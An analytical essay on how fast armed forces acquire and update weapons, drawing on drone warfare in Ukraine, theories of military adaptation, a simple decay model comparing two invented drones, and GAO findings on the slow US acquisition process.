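# Defense acquisition speed and the military balance in AI-enabled warfare

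## What acquisition speed is and how it is measured

Defense acquisition is the work of turning a military need into a weapon that units can use, and of changing that weapon once they have it. Armed forces do this at very different speeds. In Ukraine, which has been fighting off a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022, both sides develop new drones and new defenses against drones every two weeks to three months. That estimate comes from Samuel Bendett, a drone analyst whom David Axe quoted in early 2026 in an article for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis. A major American weapon program takes over twelve years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.)

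These two figures measure different things. Bendett was estimating how often something new appears in a contest between small, cheap machines that both sides already own in huge numbers. GAO measures the time from a program's formal start to the day the first units can use the weapon, and its programs include aircraft carriers and ballistic missile submarines. Dividing twelve years by two weeks therefore doesn't show that Ukraine buys weapons three hundred times faster than the United States. The difference in speed is real, but measuring it requires dividing acquisition into stages and comparing the same stages for similar weapons.

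### Four intervals

The first stage of acquisition runs from need to contract. Soldiers or planners notice that the force lacks something, and a staff writes a requirement, which states what the new weapon must do, such as fly a certain distance, carry a certain load or keep working under jamming. Officials approve the requirement, find the money and pick a supplier. In the United States, a weapon with its own approved requirement and a planned line in the budget is called a program of record. These steps all come before anyone builds anything, and they can be slow. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2024), a university group that works for the Pentagon, pointed out that when technology is changing quickly, a delay in approving the requirement can delay delivery by about the same amount of time.

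The supplier designs, builds and tests the product between contract and first delivery. GAO distinguishes linear development, in which officials fix the requirement before design begins, from iterative development, in which the requirement changes as engineers show what works. This stage can be very short if the supplier only has to modify a commercial product. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* quotes a description of Ukrainian industry in which a product could go from prototype to the front "within weeks". That figure excludes the time spent developing the prototype.

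The next stage, which people tend to forget, runs from first delivery to useful numbers. A force needs trained crews, spare parts, continued production, and a plan for using the weapon in combat. The American milestone for this stage is initial operational capability, which usually means that some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. A program can deliver hardware without reaching that milestone. The US Army's augmented-reality headset program produced thousands of headsets, but GAO reported in June 2026 that it had delivered no operational capability after three acquisition efforts in eight years. A force can also reach the milestone with only a handful of equipped units, far too few to affect a war.

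The last interval runs from a fielded version of a weapon to a changed version, such as one with a new radio, a different camera, or updated software. Unlike the other intervals, it repeats for as long as the weapon is in use.

The acquisition cycle is the time from recognizing a need to getting a usable weapon to units, so it covers the first two intervals and part of the third. The iteration cycle is the fourth interval alone, and a force that does well on one cycle can do very badly on the other.

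### One weapon, several speeds

The Wren is an invented strike drone. On 1 March 2022, frontline units report that enemy jamming is cutting off their drones before they reach their targets. The army signs a contract for a better drone, the Wren, on 1 September 2023. The first ten Wrens arrive on 1 March 2025, and by 1 September 2025 one company can fly and repair them. On 1 March 2026 a whole brigade has Wrens, which was the army's original goal. On 29 March the enemy shifts its jamming to new frequencies, and on 12 April the brigade gets a version with a changed radio.

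| Clock starts | Clock stops | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| Units report the need | Brigade equipped | 4 years |
| Units report the need | First company can use it | 3½ years |
| Contract signed | First company can use it | 2 years |
| Contract signed | First ten delivered | 18 months |
| Brigade equipped | Changed version arrives | 6 weeks |
| Enemy shifts its jamming | Changed version arrives | 2 weeks |

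Every row is true, but different people will cite different rows. The supplier will cite the eighteen months, the army's press office the two weeks, and a hostile member of parliament the four years. The six-week figure also depends on the chosen starting date. The first change took more than seven months if measured from when the first company could use the drone.

Real measurements vary in the same way. Antón (2026), in *Recent Improvements in Acquisition Speed to Initial Operational Capability*, studied the same class of major American programs that GAO puts at twelve years and found much shorter times. Programs begun since January 2010 took 5.1 years on average, against 8.1 years for older ones. Antón started the clock at the formal decision to begin full development or production, whereas GAO sometimes starts earlier, at a preceding prototyping effort. Antón also counted only programs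 that had reached initial operational capability, while GAO includes planned dates for programs still under way.

Counting only finished programs makes recent ones look faster. Antón's data ended in April 2025, so a program begun in 2018 could enter the sample only if it finished within about seven years, while one begun in 1985 had four decades to finish. Some of the improvement may well be real, but the method inherently tends to exclude slow recent programs, so 5.1 years would be an optimistic forecast for a program starting today. Antón also cautions that the recent group has only 24 programs, which may differ from the older ones in type and complexity.

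Acquisition times measured from program start also omit the years spent on cancelled predecessors. Tate (2016), in *Acquisition Cycle Time*, gave the example of the US Marine Corps, which had been trying since 1995 to acquire a fast amphibious troop carrier, under three successive program names, and did not expect to field one before 2025. That is at least thirty years from the need, but a count from program start would restart with each new name.

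Another common mistake is to confuse duration with delay. Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reported GAO's average total time as an average delay. CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, distinguishes the two by reporting both cycle time and its percentage growth over the first estimate. A program planned for ten years that takes twelve has a cycle time of twelve years, a delay of two years, and growth of 20 percent.

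Comparisons between countries usually go wrong by mixing intervals. Axe's article for CEPA compares a three- or four-year American development cycle with a war that evolves "12 times faster". Three years divided by three months gives 12, and four years divided by two weeks gives 104, but both ratios compare the time to develop a weapon with the time to change one. The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025) reports that new battlefield technology in Ukraine lasted about seven months before replacement in 2022 and only four to six weeks by early 2025. These figures are also easy to misread, because a short service life reflects how fast the enemy makes things obsolete as much as how fast the buyer works. The same article describes a Ukrainian mobile drone-repair workshop that waited nine months for certification.

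### Drones, jamming and autonomy

Most of the examples of fast change involve drones. An FPV (first-person-view) drone is small and cheap, and a pilot steers it through its onboard camera, usually for a single strike. A one-way attack drone flies to its target and explodes there. The best-known long-range model is Iran's Shahed, which Russia copies and builds in quantity. Zagorodnyuk (2026) writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that recent Russian attacks have used almost a thousand such drones in a night. Weapons like these are attritable, meaning cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them.

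A countermeasure is any enemy change, technical or tactical, that reduces a weapon's effect. Many countermeasures in Ukraine are forms of electronic warfare, which means jamming, deceiving or locating an enemy's radio, radar and satellite navigation signals. An officer interviewed in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) compares a drone's radio link to a song, which a jammer can drown out with a louder speaker or, more cleverly, play a second rapper over at the same tempo to obscure the words. Some drones turn back toward their last good signal when they meet jamming, so the officer's unit switches its jammer on and off to keep them circling until they run out of fuel. The unit has also used spoofing, which means sending a drone false commands while posing as its operator.

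Russia has responded to Ukrainian jamming by putting larger antennas on its Shahed drones. *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026) cites intelligence officials and experts who say Ukraine now needs roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded drone. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which leaves no radio link to jam.

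Russia's jet-powered attack drones are another example. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reports that nearly half of them got through at the start of summer 2026. By early December, Ukraine's commander-in-chief put the interception rate at 80 percent and called the remaining fifth "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). The recent rates come from the Ukrainian military, which has an interest in looking effective, though the commander-in-chief's comment was not boastful.

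Countermeasures can be tactical as well as electronic. In the autumn of 2025, Russian armored units waited for fog because most Ukrainian drones carried daylight cameras. Ukraine then fitted thermal cameras to a significant share of its drones, and Russian gains fell from about 27 square miles a day in early December to four by the end of the year. Axe attributes the slowdown to the cameras. The timing fits, but Russia was also taking very heavy losses that month, so the dates alone cannot separate the two causes.

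Autonomy is the share of navigation, target recognition and attack that a system performs without a human operator. It ranges from a drone that holds its course after losing its signal to one that finds, chooses and strikes a target by itself. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping the MilTech War* that AI at the front in Ukraine mostly does narrow jobs, such as guiding a drone over the last stretch to its target, while humans keep control of the decision to kill. The small vision program on such a drone is very different from a frontier model, which is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and being ahead in one kind of AI does not guarantee being ahead in the other. An army might use a frontier model to sort intelligence, write software or plan an operation.

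### Four explanations of military advantage

The military balance is the relative ability of two sides to achieve their aims by force against each other. It depends on what each side is trying to do, so it cannot be measured by counting tanks or drones alone. The political scientist Stephen Biddle sorted theories of victory into three families, which the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) lists as numerical preponderance, technological superiority and force employment. The debate over AI-enabled warfare includes a modern version of each, plus a newer theory that does not fit the scheme very well.

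Speed of adaptation is the newest concept. Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defense minister from 2019 to 2020, argues that the decisive advantage goes to whoever shortens the loop between combat experience, technical change and redeployment. Brull (2026), who runs a company that sells materials for drones, makes the same case more bluntly in *The drone war is becoming a race to adapt, rather than perfect*. The claim covers changes in how a force buys, trains, organizes and fights, as well as changes to its equipment. If the claim is right, any single technical lead should be short-lived, and the side that adapts faster should keep regaining the edge even when its weapons start out worse. A superior weapon that its owner cannot alter should lose its advantage within months of facing a competent enemy.

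A second view is that military advantage depends mainly on the quality of AI models. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, opened its January 2026 AI strategy by claiming that AI will redefine the character of military affairs over the next decade. The strategy requires the latest models to reach the force within 30 days of public release, a goal it calls "AI model parity", according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). It also names speed as a decisive variable, so the Pentagon is pursuing both speed and model quality. On this view, a side with clearly better models should find targets sooner, plan better and suffer fewer losses, even against an enemy that adapts just as quickly. A side whose models are a generation behind should get worse results on the battlefield, and the advantage of better models should grow as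 autonomy spreads.

Vitaliy Goncharuk, who used to chair Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, disagrees with both camps. Innovation "is not the decisive factor", Goncharuk told The Strategist; the real competition is in scaling, the ability to produce more. This is the case for numbers and industrial depth, where depth means being able to go on replacing losses, components included, for years. It has some old mathematics behind it, which *Drones and the Changing Character of War* applies to drones. In the square law of the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, sides A and B shoot at each other, and each side's losses depend on how many enemies are firing and how effective each one is:

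dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

Here α and β are the effectiveness of a single weapon on side A and side B. The quantity αA² − βB² then stays constant throughout the fight, so a side's strength is the quality of its weapons times the square of their number. A force half the size needs weapons four times as good to match its enemy. The law assumes that every weapon can reach every enemy, which real battlefields rarely allow. Still, it predicts that the side that builds more good-enough weapons should win a long war even if its designs lag, and that copying the enemy's inventions should be nearly as useful as making them.

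The last factor is skill in using forces, which Biddle calls force employment. One review of Biddle's book, *Military Power* (2005), says it argues that doctrine matters at least as much as the size of armies or the sophistication of their technology. Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, apply similar reasoning to Ukraine. They argue that medieval cavalry dominated because the states that once trained disciplined infantry had collapsed, and that drones look decisive today because Russia could not coordinate infantry, armor, artillery and aircraft well enough to keep moving. They concede that nobody has yet seen drones in a large battle between moving armies, before either side has dug in. If they are right, the same drones should do far less damage to a force that maneuvers well and attacks the drone crews, and two armies with the same equipment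 and iteration cycles but different skill should get very different results.

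## Why a faster cycle can beat a better weapon

Armies can copy a weapon far more easily than the training, staff work and supply that make it useful. Several theories of military power start from this fact, and each explains why a force with ordinary equipment might beat a better-equipped one. They differ on who can gain the advantage and how long it lasts.

### Who can adopt an innovation

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, set out adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argued that to adopt a new technology, a state needs both the money to buy or build it and an organization that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. An expensive and disruptive innovation spreads slowly, so the first force to master it can keep an edge for years, while a cheap one that fits existing habits spreads too quickly to give anyone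 a lasting advantage.

Money is easier to measure than organization. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz assessed organization by how broadly a military defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how old it is. He counted age from the last change of regime or the last major war the state lost, on the assumption that older organizations are more rigid. These are rough measures. Horowitz (2018) conceded in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that arguments about a military's culture risk being circular, because it is hard to know whether a force can adopt something until it has tried.

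The same article describes what happened with the aircraft carrier. Britain's Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but was the best in the world at using battleships and saw the carrier mainly as a base for planes that would spot targets for battleship guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield with its own striking power. Such carriers were hard to copy even after everyone understood the idea, and the Soviet Union tried for decades and failed.

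Organizational change can be slow even when the equipment costs almost nothing. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives the example of the US Army's fitness test. The Army began developing a replacement for its push-ups, sit-ups and two-mile run in 2013 and arrived at the current version in June 2025. That took about 12 years, close to GAO's average for a major weapon program.

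Small drones are cheap and use mostly commercial parts, so Horowitz's theory implies that they should spread fast and that any lasting advantage would have to come from reorganizing a force around them. The war in Ukraine fits the first prediction, since Russia and Ukraine each build millions of uncrewed systems a year, most of them FPV drones.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, makes a related argument about whole economies in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*. He says a technology changes the balance of power only when it reaches the people who could use it. This matters most for general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which can improve almost any industry. The country that invents such a technology may gain less from it than a country with more engineers who can put it to work.

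*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) uses the history of electricity to apply the idea to armed forces. Factories gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came after owners rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor. Militaries also took decades to absorb electricity, which they used for radio, searchlights, submarines and aiming guns. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to build on the lead. Russian electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

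Horowitz thought commercial AI might spread fast enough to narrow the gap between militaries, but Ding and Dafoe reply that latecomers don't inevitably catch up, because the benefits go to militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Both could be right about different things, since a drone design or a trained model can be copied to another country in a day, while the engineers who can fix it take years to train. NDU Press (2021), the US National Defense University's publisher, carried a similar warning that software could help a force adapt faster only if the force invests in people who can write it.

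If Ding is right, a two-week iteration cycle depends on an industrial base that took decades to build and that a country can't create by decree after a war starts. But the evidence is fairly thin, because electricity is a single technology and Britain and Russia in 1904 differed in many ways besides their power stations.

### Fast decisions and fast changes

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and Air Force colonel, put speed at the center of a theory of combat that he presented mostly in briefings, from the 1970s on. He described fighting as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. He considered the most important step to be orienting, which means using training, experience and expectations to make sense of what one sees. A side that completes the loop faster changes the situation before the enemy has finished reacting to the previous one. The enemy's actions then no longer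 fit the situation, and after a few rounds the enemy also becomes confused.

Boyd's favorite evidence came from the Korean War. The Soviet-built MiG-15 could climb faster and fly higher than the American F-86, but the F-86 gave its pilot a better view and could switch more quickly from one maneuver to another. American pilots shot down many more MiGs than they lost F-86s. But many of the Chinese and North Korean pilots they fought had little training, so the record doesn't show how much the quick transitions helped.

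A pilot's decision loop takes seconds, while changing the radio in every drone in a brigade takes weeks and involves programmers, factories and instructors away from the front. *The Quick and the Dead*, a March 2026 Hudson Institute report by Clark, Crone and Patt, argues that the slower process matters more. A brilliant decision helps the unit that makes it until the enemy finds a countermeasure. A force that can change its software, electronic signatures, hardware and doctrine between engagements can answer that countermeasure and the next one.

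The 2026 American air campaign against Iran was fast in Boyd's sense. According to an intelligence official cited by Steckler, computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude model raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Steckler judges that this brought no strategic success and didn't change how the United States fights. The bombing may have failed for political reasons that no acquisition system could fix, but the case shows that faster targeting is not enough to win.

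### The Hudson argument

Clark and colleagues claim that the side that learns faster from one engagement to the next can win decisively, even against an enemy with more firepower and better equipment. They call the method "adaptation in contact". Engineers use data from combat and intelligence collection to change tactics, software and the setup of weapons. The force checks the changes and sends them to units before the enemy can react, and the next engagement produces new data. The main example is Ukraine's naval drones in the Black Sea, which changed from one engagement to the next.

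Clark and colleagues compare two earlier revolutions in warfare. The United States developed guided weapons and data networks first and used them to great effect against Iraq in 1991, but other countries later acquired them. Railroads and telegraph lines, by contrast, were available to every major power in Europe by the late nineteenth century, but only Prussia built the organization to exploit them, which let its armies gather faster than their opponents could respond. Clark and colleagues expect the next revolution to follow the railroad pattern, because AI, cloud computing, software tools and cheap sensors are on sale worldwide. They write that the military that first learns to exploit these technologies could gain a "potentially insurmountable advantage".

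The history of railroads doesn't really support the word "insurmountable". Horowitz uses the same Prussian example and adds that other armies then reorganized to match. Commercial demand for freight also spread dense rail networks around the world, which made it hard for any country to keep an advantage in rail. But Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, before its rivals had caught up, so a temporary advantage can still decide a war.

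Clark and colleagues see three barriers to faster learning in the United States. The people who fight are separate from the people who equip them. Intelligence agencies and military operations work under different legal authorities, so battlefield data can wait weeks for a classification review. Budgets are based on predictions of what the force will need, so moving money to a current problem can take months and formal approvals can take years. They propose "digital rails" made up of pipelines that carry combat data to engineers, simulations that test changes, and secure channels that deliver updates within hours. They want separate loops for different missions, so that the slowest-changing weapons don't slow down everything else. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, agrees that the American problem in military AI is institutional rather than technological.

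Clark discussed the report in a podcast interview, From the Crow's Nest's *Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare*, and some of Clark's comments weaken the claim about decisive victory. Clark said that Ukraine held off a much larger army by adapting faster, but that Russia has since begun to keep up, which is part of the reason for the stalemate. Clark also said that the spread of technology makes decisive results hard for anyone to achieve, citing Iran's ability to close the Strait of Hormuz even after weeks of American strikes. On this account, adapting quickly may save a weaker force from defeat without giving it a way to win. Clark is also helping the Pentagon choose its investments in this kind of infrastructure, and so has a stake in the recommendation.

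### A simple model

Clark and colleagues say they demonstrate their claim both analytically and with events in Ukraine. The much simpler calculation below, which uses invented numbers and is not part of the Hudson analysis, illustrates how speed can outweigh quality.

Suppose an army must choose between two strike drones, the Swan and the Finch. When new, the Finch is only 60 percent as effective as the Swan, but it gets an update every month, while the Swan gets one every 24 months. Both become less effective as the enemy adapts, and each update restores a drone to its original effectiveness.

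Write E for a drone's effect just after an update, T for the number of months between updates, and t for the time constant of the decay, which is how long the effect takes to fall to about 37 percent of its starting value. After s months the effect is E·exp(−s/t). Averaging this from one update to the next gives

average effect = E(t/T)(1 − exp(−T/t))

If t is 3 months, a drone loses half its effect about every two months. The Swan's effect averages 0.125 and the Finch's 0.51. The Swan does so badly because it is obsolete for most of its life, retaining less than 2 percent of its effect a year after an update.

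| Time constant of decay (t) | Swan: E = 1.0, updated every 24 months | Finch: E = 0.6, updated monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.042 | 0.379 |
| 3 months | 0.125 | 0.510 |
| 12 months | 0.432 | 0.576 |
| 20 months | 0.582 | 0.585 |
| 60 months | 0.824 | 0.595 |

The better weapon comes out ahead once t reaches a little over 20 months. If the enemy takes years to find an answer, as it might with a very quiet submarine, the army should buy the better weapon and wait. The case for speed therefore depends on the weapon, and it's strongest for weapons that rely on a radio link or a recognizable pattern of behavior.

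With t at 3 months, the Swan can also catch up without monthly updates. It matches the Finch if it is updated about every four and a half months, and with quarterly updates it wins with an average of 0.63. Weekly updates would raise the Finch's average only from 0.51 to 0.58. Most of the benefit comes from shortening the update interval to roughly the enemy's response time, and quality matters again once the interval is that short.

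Averages can be misleading for short wars. For about the first two months after an update, the Swan is the better drone even with fast decay. An army that could choose when to fight, and finish quickly, might reasonably prefer it. Earlier combat models by the American military historian Trevor Dupuy also included an advantage that fades. According to the Dupuy Institute, Dupuy let the effects of surprise last three days, declining by one-third each day.

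How fast a weapon loses its effect depends on how the enemy can respond. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues, 2018) lists the ways attackers respond to a new defense: they can switch tactics or targets, hide, go around it, attack it directly, or put up with it. Several of these require no new technology, so a weapon's effect can start falling within days. To estimate t, an army would need weekly hit rates for each version of a weapon. The Strategist reported service lives of four to six weeks from Ukraine, but these can't substitute for hit rates, because a unit may replace a drone that still works when it gets something better.

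### What numbers can make up for

When t is 3 months, the Finch is on average 4.1 times as effective as the Swan. If 1,000 Finch crews fought 1,000 Swan crews under Lanchester's square law, with each drone at its average effect, the Finch crews would destroy all the Swan crews and lose about 130 of their own. But under that law a force's strength rises with the square of its numbers, so about 2,000 Swan crews (1,000 times the square root of 4.1) would fight them to a draw. A force can therefore offset this advantage in speed by producing twice as much.

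By the same reasoning, if redesigning the Finch every month disrupted the factories enough to halve their output, the army would lose everything it had gained from updating. However, faster decay makes mass a less practical substitute for updating. With t at 1 month, the Finch's edge is ninefold, and the Swan's owner would need three times the numbers to match it. CSIS's *Out-Adapting the Enemy* similarly argues that mass alone won't win for future American forces if the enemy adapts faster.

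The square law probably overstates the value of numbers. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay point out that it assumes nobody wastes fire on targets already destroyed, each side can use its whole force from the start, and the loser fights to the last unit. Real battles meet none of these conditions. If combat is closer to a series of duels, strength rises only in proportion to numbers, and the Swan's owner would need 4.1 times as many crews. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also caution that equations like this are unreliable when analysts use them to compare weapons in individual engagements, where the arrangement of forces can dominate the outcome. The factor of two is best read as a sign that numbers and speed can substitute for each other, not as a measure of the rate at which they do.

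### When the assumptions fail

The Finch averages 0.51 only if every monthly update works. If only half of the updates help, at random, and the others do nothing, its average falls to 0.40. Even if only one in ten worked, the Finch would average 0.14 and still beat the Swan. Updates that do harm are a bigger problem than useless ones. If a failed update disables the drone until the next month, the Finch needs more than about one update in four to work to beat the Swan. Armies have adopted innovations that left them weaker. Testing catches such failures but takes time. Clark told From the Crow's Nest that new ideas will go unused unless testing speeds up too, and wants to do much more of it in simulation and with units already in the field.

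The model also holds the enemy's pace fixed, which is its weakest assumption. The average depends on T and t only through their ratio, so if an army halves the time between updates and the enemy halves the time it needs to respond, the average stays the same. Ryan (2025), a retired Australian general, writes that Ukraine still often out-innovates Russia but that Russian forces have become "fast followers", and that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea now form a loose bloc for learning and adapting. Frequent updates might even teach the enemy to respond faster. If practice like Russia's cut t to about a week against the Finch, while the Swan's enemy stayed slow, the Finch's average would drop to 0.15, barely above the Swan's.

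Heavy fighting can also improve an opponent in ways no engineer planned. When an army destroys the enemy's careless units, the careful ones survive to train the replacements. Dominic Johnson, a scholar at the University of Edinburgh, argues that models which predict victory for the stronger side overlook this kind of adaptation by natural selection.

Reserve supplies give a slower side time to respond. *Beyond the Battlefield* describes a simulation of attacks on infrastructure, prompted by Russia's strikes on Ukraine's power grid. The side that learned faster won over the long run, but backup equipment let defenders absorb the first hits and gave them time to repair and change their methods. The result depends on the simulation's rules, but it suggests that spare capacity and fast learning work better together than either does alone. The choice between Swan and Finch leaves out that combination.

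Finally, the model assumes that every unit receives every update at once. If half the Finch crews never get theirs and end up with useless drones, the Finch's average halves to 0.26. If updates instead reach every crew but take three months to get there from the engineers, they arrive partly out of date and the average falls to 0.19. With a delay of a little over four months, it drops below the Swan's, unless the Swan has the same delay. Ding's argument applies here on a small scale, because an excellent fix does little for an army if it reaches only one brigade.

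Constant change also makes training and repair harder, since instructors and mechanics have to relearn the equipment with each version. In an interview with From the Crow's Nest, Clark proposes keeping common training and supply for the ships, aircraft and units that serve everywhere. For fast-changing systems specific to one region, Clark would have the companies that make them do much more of the operating and maintenance. The number of units a force could update each month would then depend partly on how many of those companies' technicians were willing to work near the front.

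## The standard American acquisition process

The standard American process is slow partly because past failures added rules to it. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes how each cost overrun or failed program led to new rules, until the Pentagon rewarded compliance above everything else. Most of those rules guard against real problems. The most burdensome rules apply to major defense acquisition programs, roughly those expected to cost more than $1 billion to develop or $4.5 billion to buy.

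### From requirement to production

A major program begins with a requirement. Until late 2025, a joint review called JCIDS (the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System) checked the services' requirements to keep the Army and Navy from buying two versions of the same thing, or radios that couldn't connect to each other. The review commonly took more than a year, which GAO's twelve-year average doesn't include. Changing an approved requirement could mean going through review again, so program offices had reason to keep building what the document described even after the threat had changed.

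The program also needs money. The federal fiscal year starts on October 1, and the services begin drafting each year's budget request about two years before they can spend the money. This long process gives Congress control over what the military buys, down to individual budget lines, but it also meant that planners in late 2024 had to guess what units would need in late 2026. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Steckler that a meeting with a House subcommittee felt like being "punched in the face for 30 minutes". He wanted room to experiment, but the subcommittee wanted a line-by-line account.

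Congress often finishes late as well. It then passes a continuing resolution, which continues funding at about the previous year's level and normally blocks new programs. Fiscal 2025 was the first year in history that the military spent entirely under one, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Three of the four congressional committees that handle the defense budget had marked up the 2027 request by August, according to McDougall's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026). But the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft spending bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is dated November 15, six weeks into the fiscal year it would fund.

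Senior officials review a major program before it starts maturing its technology (milestone A), enters full development (milestone B) and begins production (milestone C). These reviews should stop the government from developing an infeasible system or building one that doesn't work. At milestone B, officials also set a baseline for cost, schedule and performance, which makes later overruns visible. Preparing the documents for one review can take two years. The baseline also discourages change, because a program that adopts a better idea halfway through may appear to have missed its targets.

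Comparing a program with its baseline does reveal problems. The Air Force's Sentinel nuclear missile exceeded its cost baseline by so much that the service had to notify Congress in January 2024, and it is now restructuring the program. The estimated cost has risen by nearly $35 billion to more than $129 billion, according to GAO's June 2026 report on waste, *Weapon Systems Acquisition*.

Competition for the contract protects taxpayers from favoritism and overcharging. A large competition can take a year or more, and a losing company can then protest to GAO. GAO has 100 days to rule, and work usually stops in the meantime. After the award, changing the design means negotiating with a supplier that no longer faces a rival. Contract terms can also slow delivery. On the F-35 fighter, GAO found that the contractor could deliver up to 60 days late and still collect some of the fees meant to reward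 on-time delivery.

Development usually takes the most time. Engineers work through the design in a fixed order because correcting a drawing is much cheaper than correcting a ship. But the soldiers who will use the weapon may not get to try it for years, and by then changes are expensive.

The law also requires field tests under realistic combat conditions, with ordinary troops as the users, so that soldiers don't discover a weapon's faults in battle. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing accounts for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. The Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, flew a year after its 2012 contract, but took six more years of development and assessment before the Navy cleared it for operations in 2019. Five years later, the Navy decided to get rid of it. A significant change to a weapon can require new tests,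 so even a good fix may be delayed until a test range is available.

Factories normally build small batches first, and officials approve full-rate production after testing. This avoids building the same flaw into hundreds of units, but it keeps numbers low for years. The Navy committed early to its Constellation frigate, exercising contract options worth over $3.4 billion for six ships before finishing the design. In November 2025 it cut the planned class from 20 ships to two, and it is still reviewing whether those two will be useful. The program lost years because the Navy skipped a safeguard, so removing steps will not always make acquisition faster.

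### What the twelve-year average measures

GAO's July 2026 assessment covers 104 programs, on which the Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion. That dollar figure excludes classified programs and the cost of operating and maintaining the weapons. Of the 104 programs, 75 are major, 23 use a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, and six have not formally started. The twelve-year average applies only to the major programs.

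The headline figure is also largely a forecast. The 43 major programs that have reached initial operational capability took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 are expected to take an average of 149 months, a little over 12 years. The average for the two groups combined is about 11.4 years, so the headline figure is closer to the average for the unfinished programs than for the finished ones. GAO could not include the remaining 15 because their delivery dates are classified or don't exist. Six programs are now working out new dates, most of them because of extensive delays.

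GAO expects the average to rise. Among the 32 major programs it examined closely, two officially postponed initial capability by more than a year. Eight others postponed tests or production decisions that come before initial capability without announcing a similar delay in delivery, which makes their delivery dates doubtful.

The average also leaves out the years lost to cancelled programs. The Space Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on OCX, a new control system for GPS satellites, before cancelling it in April 2026. The Army cancelled the M-10 Booker armored vehicle after spending more than seven years on it.

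### The case for iterative development

GAO blames much of the delay on linear development, which fixes requirements at the start. A requirement fixed in 2026 for a weapon that arrives in 2038 has to anticipate twelve years of enemy countermeasures. GAO's June report adds that officials have to secure long-range funding before they know whether a program's technology, design, budget and schedule fit together. That gives them a reason to commit the money quickly, before another program takes it. GAO calls the result "fail slow", because by the time the problems are undeniable, the Pentagon has spent too much to stop easily.

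The alternative comes from commercial product development. Companies that GAO studied reconsider the case for a product at least every six months. They hold back the largest share of the money until they have validated the design of a minimum viable product, a version with just enough capability to be worthwhile to users. Engineers refine the design in simulations, test prototypes in realistic conditions, and then freeze that version's hardware so that factories can prepare. Technology that isn't ready goes into a later version, and software updates can add functions after delivery.

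Only 16 of the 48 weapon programs that GAO assessed for use of a minimum viable product had built, started or planned one that met GAO's standard. Of the 48, 45 collected or planned to collect feedback from users, but only 13 had or planned a formal agreement to keep those users involved throughout development.

GAO's evidence for the commercial method is limited because GAO chose its 14 companies partly for their reputation as innovators and their financial success. Companies that failed may have used the same methods, so the sample can't show how much the methods contributed. Weapons also differ from phones in what an early release can safely leave out. A navy can add functions to a submarine's sonar software every few months, but it can't send a crew to sea in an unfinished hull. The argument for iteration is therefore strongest for software, small drones, and the parts of a large platform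 that engineers can replace separately.

### Faster routes, and where prototypes get stuck

The middle tier of acquisition lets a program build a prototype or field a system within five years, with fewer reviews than a major program. The Pentagon plans to spend at least $49 billion on the 23 largest programs using it. To finish in five years, a program needs technology that already works, and 18 of the 40 programs that entered between 2018 and 2025 didn't have it. GAO judges a technology's maturity on a nine-level scale and usually wants level 7, at which a prototype works in realistic conditions. Some of these programs began at level 3 or 4, at which the technology is still laboratory work.

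The Air Force's new B-52 bomber engines started on this route, then moved to the major-program process, and should provide an initial capability 14 years after the start. The Air Force's hypersonic attack cruise missile has already slipped by at least a year. Officials cut its planned test flights from seven to five and still told GAO that the schedule had "effectively zero margin", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). One serious test failure would probably push it past the five-year limit.

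The five-year period can also start late. The Army put its XM30 infantry fighting vehicle on the middle-tier route in 2018, but the Pentagon counts the five years from 2021, when the Army first committed money. The program didn't identify its critical technologies until seven years after joining that route, and several of them turned out to be immature.

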